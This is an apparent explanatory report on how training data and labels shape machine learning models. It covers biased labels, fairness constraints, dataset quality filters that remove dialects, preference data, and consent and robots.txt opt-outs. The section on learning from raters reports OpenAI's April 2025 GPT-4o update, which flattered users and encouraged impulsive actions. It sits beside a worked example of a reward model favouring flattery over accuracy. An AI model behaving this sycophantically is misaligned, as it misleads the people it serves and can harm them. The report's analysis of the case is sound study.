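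Ordinary models trained on diagnoses again underestimated the risk, and when they included insurance status as a feature, the error was larger for uninsured people. The two-layer model's predictions closely matched the actual rates in both groups. Its overall accuracy was 86.2 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for the ordinary models and 86.1 per cent for a model trained on the blood tests. A team looking only at overall accuracy would have seen little reason to change its model.

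The method has less information to use when the label is arrest. Let α be the effect of policing on arrests, β the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, and γ the effect of behaviour on arrests. Arrest records show only the total effect of neighbourhood, α + βγ. If γ is 0.4, a total of 0.40 could mean that α is 0.40 and β is zero, or that α is 0.32 and β is 0.2. In simulations with priors centred on the true values, the two-layer model predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on offending itself. When the assumed β was wrong, its errors again varied with neighbourhood. The method is therefore more useful for crime as a sensitivity analysis, in which a team varies β and reports how much the predictions change.

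People sometimes create the labels themselves, for example by marking comments as toxic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* attributes their errors to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Its model also allows for careful annotators to disagree about the right answer. The paper applies the model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. They reviewed the answers two months later.

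The results depended on what counted as an error. If an error was an answer that differed from the consensus, errors clustered on particular items, and the odds of one were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. Some of this link arises because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the annotators' own answers. If an error was an answer that the annotator later rejected, nearly all the measured variation was between annotators rather than items.

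Rewriting confusing items can help when annotators disagree because they misunderstood the question. But if they disagree because they hold stable, considered views, a majority vote discards the minority's view, and a team may do better to keep all the answers. Models that compare annotators' answers can't detect a mistake that every annotator shares, such as relying on a grading scale for knee X-rays that leaves out a cause of pain.

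### Fairness constraints on a biased label

Some teams keep the label and require the model to meet a fairness constraint, such as approving the same share of good borrowers in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a simulation that tests such constraints on artificial data with known biases, built with researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a similar design for loans. Each artificial applicant has a salary, a city zone, a group, and a hidden score that determines the true outcome. The simulation can distort the recorded features or label for one group.

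Baumann and colleagues found that adjusting a model's scores after training could reduce unfairness from several kinds of bias, sometimes without reducing accuracy. The exception was bias in how the label measured the target. To see why, suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 600 in each would repay. The records are correct for group A, but they wrongly show a third of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, leaving only 400 recorded as repaying. A model that learns these records perfectly approves 600 people in A and 400 in B. Judged by the records, it makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies any constraint that compares error rates. In reality, it approves all the good borrowers in A but only two-thirds of those in B.

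The bank could instead require equal approval rates and lend to 600 people in each group. The extra 200 loans in B would go to people recorded as defaulters. Only about 67 of them would repay, because the model cannot distinguish the good borrowers in this group from the bad ones. The share of B's good borrowers who get a loan would rise from 67 to 78 per cent, but the bank would also make about 133 bad loans. Correcting the records would let the bank approve all 600 good borrowers in B without those bad loans.

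This result holds whatever the reason the label is wrong. Baumann's simulation has separate settings for past discrimination and poor record-keeping, but Adriaensen and colleagues note that both have the same mathematical effect on the label. It does matter whether the error is in the label or in a feature. If a credit bureau understates one group's incomes, a model that knows each applicant's group can adjust for it. Baumann and colleagues found that removing the group column in that case could introduce unfairness. In the recruiter's data, where the error is in the label, removing the column helped. A team that routinely deletes protected traits will therefore sometimes make its model worse.

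### Deciding not to predict

If no repair is good enough, an organisation can make the decision without a predictive model. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that this should be the starting point whenever machine learning would be used to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential uses, and raised seven objections to them. One objection is that the label doesn't match the target. Others are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that people change their behaviour to improve their scores, and that those who are refused can't challenge the decision effectively. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases.

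Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum age for driving licences with a predicted risk of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and the gain in safety is much smaller than the state expected. A better label would improve the predictions, but it would not stop families from moving or give a teenager who is refused a licence grounds for an appeal. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it. At present, they say, civil society has to prove the harm.

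The obvious reply is that people use proxies too. A judge who looks at a defendant's past convictions is relying partly on where police patrolled, and a welfare rule with an income limit uses income to stand for need. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that fixed rules are often crude and untested. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that the proper comparison is with what an organisation would do without the model, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". They describe research on American housing vouchers, where the priority rules combined ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs, and pursued no clearly stated outcome. (Wang, Kapoor and their two co-authors also contributed to this paper.)

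That comparison requires evidence about what happens to people, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that using data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. Both examples come from Liu and colleagues, and both involve outcomes that an institution can record, namely graduating or staying in school.

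The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is strongest when nobody can measure the target even for a small sample, as with undetected crime. A court can't show that a model trained on arrests predicts offending better than a judge, because it has no record of actual offending to check either against. A short published rule has the same problem, but a defendant can at least read it and dispute the proxy it uses.

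## What is the target of a generative model, and how can its data get it wrong?

The developer of a language model wants it to produce text that will be useful to the people who prompt it. Nobody has a record of that text, so the developer uses existing documents as a proxy. The training data has no label column that the developer could question.

Let q(x) be the share of the training set that consists of text x, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The average training penalty is the sum of two terms:

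H(q) + KL(q ‖ m)

The first term, the entropy of the training set, depends only on the documents. The second measures how far the model's distribution m is from the documents' distribution q, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. An ideal model would therefore reproduce the training set's mix of texts, including the mistakes, so choosing the documents amounts to specifying the output. As with biased labels, more data from the same sources will bring m closer to q without bringing q closer to what users want.

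If a dialect makes up 5 per cent of the training set, that share determines how many examples the model can learn it from. The dialect won't appear in exactly 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers, though, because those also depend on the prompt and on later training.

### How a filter changes what the model imitates

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use *quality filters* to decide which pages to keep. If p(x) is the distribution of documents in the crawl, and a filter keeps document x with probability w(x), the training set has the distribution

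q(x) = w(x) · p(x) / Z

where Z is the share of the whole crawl that the filter keeps. Suppose that a tenth of a million documents are in a dialect, and that the filter keeps 15 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest.

| | Dialect | Other documents | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Training set | 15,000 | 270,000 | 5.3% |

The crawl has one dialect document for every 9 others, and the training set has one for every 18. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so a filter that kept 45 per cent of dialect documents and 90 per cent of the others would have the same effect on the dialect's share. When developers use several filters in a row, the ratios multiply. A second filter with the same two rates would leave one dialect document for every 36 others, or 2.7 per cent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*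 (2026) points out that even the step that checks which language a page is in can remove minority dialects, because the software is unreliable for them.

C4, a real training set, exists both with and without a filter that removes pages containing any word on a block list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They found 447,032 in the unfiltered version and 280,604 in the filtered one. The filter removed 37 per cent of these documents but only about 8 per cent of all documents, so their share of the data fell by about a third. It also changed the mix of dialect features. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterwards.

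The counts are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of what the block list removed was probably spam.

### What early filters treated as quality

No document comes with a measurement of its quality, so filters rely on a proxy. For GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, the proxy was resemblance to books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description by training a classifier to distinguish such texts from random web pages. The classifier was 91.7 per cent accurate. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They had collected the articles without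 asking the students and used them only for testing.

Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect when the others were held constant. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were double, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or where the share of people living in urban areas was 14 points higher. But these effects add up. One school might be in a county that is 80 per cent rural, where 15 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another of the same size and type might be in a county that is 10 per cent rural, where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The researchers' equation predicts that articles from the second school would score about 10 points higher on average.

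All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter made more difference to individual articles. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. News sites that fact-checkers considered unreliable scored no differently from reliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the question an essay answered predicted its score far better than its mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

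The filter was meant only to remove junk, and these results don't show that it fails to do so. But it also affected genuine writing, because GPT-3's developers were more likely to keep a document the higher it scored.

Filters for captioned images have used a different proxy. CLIP, another OpenAI model, converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the image. DataComp is a public benchmark for choosing training data. Its researchers kept the 30 per cent of image-caption pairs with the highest similarity, partly because models trained on them were better at classifying images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs and found that captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

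English captions made up 35.5 per cent of a sample, and 48 per cent of them passed the filter. The filtering formula gives them a share of about 57 per cent after filtering. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it can give a low score to a perfect description in a language it barely represents. Its score is a less accurate proxy for some groups than for others, which is one of the three faults Suresh and Guttag list.

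Among images with a single face, software classified 42 per cent more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64 per cent more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removes more of what was already scarce. However, images of girls and young women passed the filter more often than those of boys and men of the same age, and images that the researchers' method grouped as Black passed more often than those it grouped as White. The study gives better evidence of what the filter removed than of why, because the software can misjudge gender and race, and some differences may come from how carefully websites write their captions.

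### Filters trained on a language model's ratings

Newer filters often begin with a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, Llama 3 rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating every page this way would cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings and ran it on the whole crawl. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a similar design. Its developers trained a very fast classifier, using pages rated above 4, textbooks and other selected material as good examples.

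The result is a chain of proxies like the one at CarCorp. The small model's score stands in for the large model's rating, which stands in for educational value, which stands in for whatever makes a page useful for training.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two Nvidia filters reacted more strongly. Depending on the filter, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

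Clear organisation is arguably part of what makes a page educational, so a small rise in score would be reasonable. But students who rated 100 pages by the same written criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

A filter for educational style can remove nearly all of a dialect. Deas and colleagues classified about 0.03 per cent of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered from FineWeb, the share was 0.0009 per cent, about a thirtieth as much. Some of that drop is due to genre, since song lyrics and social media posts are rarely educational.

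The researchers also compared how 16 filters scored web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so favoring text that resembles Wikipedia doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage.

Other filters look for offensive content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. The paper concludes that all the filters flag marginalised groups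 too often, but its data don't fully support this, because a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for the web as a whole. The students also disagreed with each other about 15 per cent of the time. Still, one would expect such results from a word list, which can't distinguish a health leaflet from pornography if both use the same words.

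### The case for filtering

Without filters, a model would learn to imitate spam, broken formatting and hate speech in proportion to how common they are online. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) links factual errors and bad formatting in training data to false statements and incoherence in a model's output. But it also cites evidence that models can tolerate moderate noise when learning to reason step by step.

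Experiments support the general point. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web pages they had filtered by resemblance to various reference collections. In most cases, stricter filtering improved the models' accuracy on school science questions. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports consistently better results from further training on filtered Romanian text than on unfiltered text.

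Filters can also reduce harm, including to the groups whose writing they remove. Native speakers of African American Language judged more of the texts to be stereotyping or inappropriate in the version of C4 without the block list than in the version with it, although they often disagreed about individual texts. Stranisci and colleagues cite research by Shayne Longpre and others, which found that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce unsafe output but somewhat worsens its performance on benchmarks.

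A developer doesn't have to keep only the top few per cent of documents. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from removing bad ones. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, took that approach with its web pages, using a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold so that it removed only noise.

Developers can also change the rules for particular kinds of text. The default filters for the Arabic model *Jais 3* (2026) would have removed 21.3 per cent of its literature collections. Its developers reduced this to 4.3 per cent by removing a limit on length and making the check for common words ignore Arabic vowel marks. For a collection of dialect texts, they switched off nine rules and corrected the list of bad words. Someone has to examine what each rule removes, which takes more work than lowering a threshold, but the filter can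 stay strict for other text.

### What would show that a filter tracks quality?

A filter that improves benchmark results selects text that is useful for those benchmarks, but the text it discards isn't necessarily bad, particularly when the benchmarks contain almost no writing of that kind. Deas and colleagues make this point about African American Language.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a more demanding test, which they call *data-conditioning*. Suppose a filter ranks one set of documents as clean and another as dirty. Train one model on each, using the same method and number of documents, and measure how badly each predicts new dirty documents. The clean set is better conditioned if

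loss of clean-trained model on dirty text ≤ loss of dirty-trained model on dirty text

A model trained on clean text can predict dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. Training is imperfect, and a model can learn more about language from well-formed sentences than from scrambled ones, even when the scrambled ones are more like the text it has to predict. When the researchers created bad data by shuffling the words in some documents, models trained on sets with less shuffling usually predicted the more heavily shuffled sets better. This pattern did not appear when the researchers ranked data with a quality classifier. They conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject.

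A developer who regards a dialect as noise could run this test with small models. If a model trained on standard text predicts the dialect worse than one trained on the dialect itself, the dialect contains patterns that the standard text lacks. The test can't settle every decision about filtering, though. Hate speech may also contain patterns that other text lacks, and a developer can still have good reasons to remove it because of the harm it does. The filter then needs to identify harmful text.

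Developers could also test a filter with the checks for construct validity that apply to any label. People who know a dialect or subject could rate how useful documents are for a stated purpose. A filter that measures quality would keep equally useful documents at similar rates, whoever wrote them, and its scores would change little when someone rewrote a page without improving it. The developer could also train one model on the filtered set and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare them on writing from people whose documents the filter tends to remove. The filters in these studies have passed some tests of usefulness, but the tests of validity provide little evidence that they measure quality.

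### Learning from what raters choose

After a language model has learned to imitate documents, developers usually train it further on preference data. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, a and b, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(rater picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If a scores one point more than b, raters pick a 73 per cent of the time. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to produce these scores. Developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

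The formula does not include whether an answer helped. Suppose raters respond to both help and flattery. A blunt, correct answer gets 2 points for help and none for flattery, while a flattering, less accurate one gets 1.5 for help and 1 for flattery. The flattering answer leads by half a point, so raters pick it 62 per cent of the time, and a perfectly trained reward model gives it the higher score. Flattery distorts these ratings as the pay penalty distorts the recruiter's data, except that the chatbot can produce more flattery in response.

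Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

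The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can immediately rate advice to leave a job, but may not know for months whether it was good.

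The checks before release had the same weakness as the proxy. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage showed that they liked it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

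This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs signal, so the case doesn't prove that user ratings alone caused the problem. It still shows that a test based on approval can fail to detect that a model has become too sycophantic.

### What values do preference datasets contain?

An audit before training might catch some problems. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 entries from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic into seven categories of value. Information seeking accounted for 37 per cent and wisdom or knowledge for 31 per cent, while justice and the rights of people and animals came last with 3 per cent. They then trained a classifier on these entries and applied it to the full dataset and two others. Knowledge was the largest category in each dataset and justice the smallest. People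 agreed with 84 per cent of the 500 classifier results they checked.

These figures reflect what people asked more than what raters preferred. In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned 33.8 per cent of the chosen conversations and 33.7 per cent of the rejected ones to knowledge. For justice, both figures were 1.76 per cent. A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and at this level of detail there is almost none. An auditor would have to compare the two answers to each prompt to find out what a reward model would learn from the choices.

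In one entry, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer went along with the request and suggested redefining the word "woman". When both answers are bad, the better one is still labelled "preferred", and the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent that both were unacceptable. A dataset could avoid this by letting raters reject both.

### Collecting preferences from more people

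Raters also differ from one another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tried to record more of this variety in PRISM, a dataset they released in 2024. They recruited a demographically balanced group of people, who discussed topics related to values with 21 language models and compared the models' answers.

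*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) argues that recruiting varied people isn't enough if the answers they choose between are alike. This is because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on r(a) − r(b), so any quality that both answers share cancels out. For example, if a grieving user would like a religious reply but both answers are secular, the user's choice can't show that preference.

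The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or individual freedom, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. When a model answered a prompt four times independently, at least one answer favoured traditional values only 15 per cent of the time.

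Asking a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values raised that figure to 60 per cent. The researchers then used four standard methods to try to train models towards particular values. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers and much better with the more varied ones. Another language model judged these results. It had agreed with human labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

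Meta used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. People use chatbots in far more countries than these, but at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where they disagree. A single reward score hides that disagreement. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a secular reply and 40 per cent a religious one, the secular reply scores 0.4 points higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give it to everyone.

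## On what terms should people's data and labour be used?

Gururangan and colleagues ran high-school newspapers through a quality filter without asking the students who wrote the articles. Suppose a developer trains a language model on one of those newspapers, including a student's article about a classmate's recovery from an eating disorder, and pays a worker to rate the article's quality. The classmate, the writer and the rater have all contributed to the model, but they might object to different things.

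The classmate who agreed to talk to a student reporter has a claim to privacy, and may not want a chatbot to repeat the story to an employer ten years later. The writer may want credit, a share of any profit, or a say in who uses the article. The rater sells labour, and so has a claim to fair pay, safe conditions and an honest account of what the work is for.

When several people have claims on the same data, permission from one doesn't settle the claims of the others. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a "Creative Commons loophole", in which dataset builders treat a photographer's open licence as consent from the people in the photograph. The licence lifts copyright restrictions, but the photographer has no right to give away someone else's privacy. The same problem arises with text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, which includes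 40 million pages of American court decisions. Anyone may copy them, yet they name litigants and witnesses, many of whom had little choice about appearing. The developers removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but that leaves the names in place.

### Consent for one use, publication for one audience

People can give informed consent only to a purpose they know about. A patient who lets a hospital use an X-ray to study knee pain has not thereby agreed to let an insurer use it to set premiums. Andrews and colleagues describe researchers who obtained consent for face images and then trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics objected that the technology could help China's surveillance of Uyghurs, and it is unclear whether the participants knew enough to consider that risk.

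Putting something in public doesn't make it available for every purpose either. Anyone in the street can see who walks into a clinic, but a person who photographed every visitor for a year and sold the list would violate the visitors' reasonable expectations. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the idea that information comes with norms from the setting in which people shared it. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found photographs of 170 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset of links to images, after checking less than 0.0001 per cent of it. Many came from family blogs and videos that few people had seen.

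Publishing something suggests consent to some uses of it. People who post a recipe expect strangers to read it, copy it and cook from it, and they may not mind if a model learns from it too. But someone who posted a recipe in 2012 could not have had language models in mind, so their silence about training is poor evidence that they agree to it.

### Asking first

Under informed opt-in, a collector states the purpose, asks each person for consent in plain language, records the answer and provides a way to withdraw. Anyone who doesn't answer has not consented. For children, Andrews and colleagues want a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement. They also suggest websites where participants can approve or refuse each new use, or a board of participants that decides for everyone. Sony AI built its image dataset FHIBE with participants' consent.

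Even a genuine request can pressure people. Andrews and colleagues cite an effort to reduce racial bias in image data by recruiting homeless people of colour, who may have found a small payment hard to refuse.

Scale is the other difficulty. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed German text, calls it infeasible to get consent from the people who originally wrote the web pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) counts almost 16 million web domains in the C4 training dataset. Writing to their owners at one minute per domain would take about 130 years of full-time work and would still not reach the people the pages describe.

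If someone withdraws from an opt-in dataset, the collector can delete their record and send later users a copy without it. But a model already trained on the record stays the same unless its developer retrains it.

### Licences

A licence lets the owner of a work set the terms of use once, for everybody. *The Common Pile* accepts only licences that allow any use, so it excludes those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. It describes two problems with relying on licences. Someone who doesn't own a work may repost it under an open licence, which is known as licence laundering. And a licence on a collection may not cover the works in it. Several well-known web datasets carry an open licence, for example, but the people who wrote the individual pages keep their copyright.

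An open licence is also weaker evidence of agreement than an answer to a direct question. Many licences cover uses not yet invented, and *The Common Pile* acknowledges that an owner who chose one may never have thought of language models. Withdrawing is harder too, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. Owners can stop offering a work on open terms, but people who already hold a copy can keep using it, along with any models trained on it.

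### Opting out

Most websites use robots.txt, a type of text file that dates from 1994, to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site they should not visit. A newspaper can name GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and ask it not to visit any page. Anything the file doesn't restrict is treated as permitted. The site's owner also decides for everyone on the site, so the classmate in the school newspaper can't use robots.txt to opt out. FFHQ, a dataset of faces scraped from the web, lets people ask for removal, but Andrews and colleagues point out that people who don't know they are in it can't use that option.

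Longpre and colleagues measured how quickly website owners began to refuse AI crawlers. They retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt files from 2016 to April 2024 for roughly 3,950 of the largest domains in three public training sets and 10,000 domains chosen at random. They counted a domain's text as restricted if its file barred at least one of the main AI organisations' crawlers from the whole site. About 1 per cent of all text was restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose in a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and for news sites it reached nearly 45 per cent.

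These figures count text as restricted even if only one crawler is blocked, so they overstate what most developers would lose. Among C4's largest domains, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of the text but Meta from only 4.1 per cent. However, terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, often on sites whose robots.txt allowed it, and most crawlers don't take those terms into account.

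Newer counts can't simply extend that series, because they cover different sites and don't weight them by the amount of text. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news standards body IPTC, checked 504 publishers. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* covers the top sites in Britain and America. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 start-ups. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) and Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted files that mention GPTBot, including those that allow it.

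| Sites | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top US and UK news sites | 81% (US) and 77% (UK) block training crawlers | Press Gazette |
| News publishers, 2026 | 38.1% block GPTBot; about half block no AI crawler | IPTC |
| Start-ups, October 2026 | 3.2% block a training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
| 1,000 most popular sites, July 2025 | Almost 21% mention GPTBot | Calvano |
| The web at large, 2025 | 4.5% mention GPTBot, up from 2.9% in 2024 | HTTP Archive |

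News publishers sell what they write, while a start-up uses its website to attract customers. Owners also distinguish between uses of their content. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 39 of 70 large publishers completely block GPTBot, but only 16 block the crawler that feeds OpenAI's search results. *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024) reports that some publishers allow AI crawlers because they want chatbots to show their journalism.

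These refusals change what a model learns from. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, according to Mehri and colleagues' summary of *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). Developers who respect robots.txt and do nothing to compensate may end up with a larger share of unreliable news in their training data.

### What a refusal achieves, and what it costs

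Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while varying the rules on their university's sites. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Refusals can also come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, an image dataset built from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt. The paper still found about 353,000 robots.txt files that named that crawler. Many owners probably added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. CommonPool's users then download the images with other software, which the rule doesn't name.

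Developers can apply a website's refusal to pages collected before the site refused. Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, was trained on web crawls made between 2013 and 2024. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how the developers checked the robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English domains, up to a million of each, as they stood in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, they removed all its pages, including those collected before it had such a rule. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. When they couldn't find a file, they kept the pages, treating the lack of a refusal as permission.

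Refusing may also harm the owner. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared large publishers that blocked AI crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, weekly visits were about 7 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar fall, though with more uncertainty. The data end in May 2024, when chatbots sent publishers few readers, so lost links can't explain much of the fall. Zhao and Berman suspect that people visited less because chatbots no longer mentioned the publishers. If blocking does reduce readership, a small newspaper may leave its site open more to avoid losing readers it needs than because it agrees to training.

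### Payment

Search engines also copy the web, but they send readers to the sites they copy. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web. In mid-2026 Google's crawler requested about five pages for every visitor it sent to a site. Anthropic's crawlers requested nearly 2,000 pages per visitor, down from 286,000 in January 2025. The ratios may exaggerate the imbalance because they miss some visits from apps. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue, because it sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

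One of those tools, Pay Per Crawl, lets a site charge crawlers for access. A crawler that requests a page is sent the price, and gets the page once it agrees to pay. Cloudflare also announced that from 15 September 2026, for sites newly joining its network, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising. If the owners of those sites did nothing, training crawlers would be kept off those pages instead of let in.

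The payments may be small. Chowdhury's sample price for training is $0.002 a page, so a newspaper with 50,000 articles would earn $100 each time a developer copied the whole archive. Large publishers can negotiate their own contracts, and FT Strategies lists 30 commercial relationships for AI or AI search. The money goes to whoever controls the site, who decides whether to share it with the people who wrote its comments or whose lives it describes.

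Cloudflare is also experimenting with paying publishers when their content appears in an answer, since the number of pages copied is a poor measure of value. This payment method can work for search, where the software can record which pages it retrieved. It is much harder to use for training, because nobody has a reliable way to trace a model's answer to specific training documents.

When a contract ends, the publisher can stop supplying new articles. The developer keeps the trained model unless the contract says otherwise.

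### Leaving after training

Each training document slightly adjusts a very large number of the model's parameters, and later documents adjust them again. Deleting a document from the dataset leaves those adjustments in place, and the model has no separate store for each document that a developer could empty instead.

The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, but training Apertus took up to 4,096 processors at once, and nobody will repeat that for a single request. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues have proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. With 20 equal parts, removing one person means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, but each model learns from much less. Developers can also train the finished model a little more so that it behaves as if it had never seen the document,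 but it is hard to prove that no trace remains. In practice, people who withdraw their data can usually expect, at best, to be left out of the next model.

A developer can limit the damage during training. Apertus's training skipped the penalty for wrong predictions on about 2 per cent of tokens, so the model never learned to predict those tokens and tends to make mistakes when reciting a passage that contains them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The model can still learn the facts in a passage, so the method protects a novelist's wording better than it protects facts about the classmate.

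LAION-5B contained links to 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, far too many for people to check. Its main filter kept images that matched their captions, so illegal images could get through. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed about a thousand. LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, took it offline. It released a repaired version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

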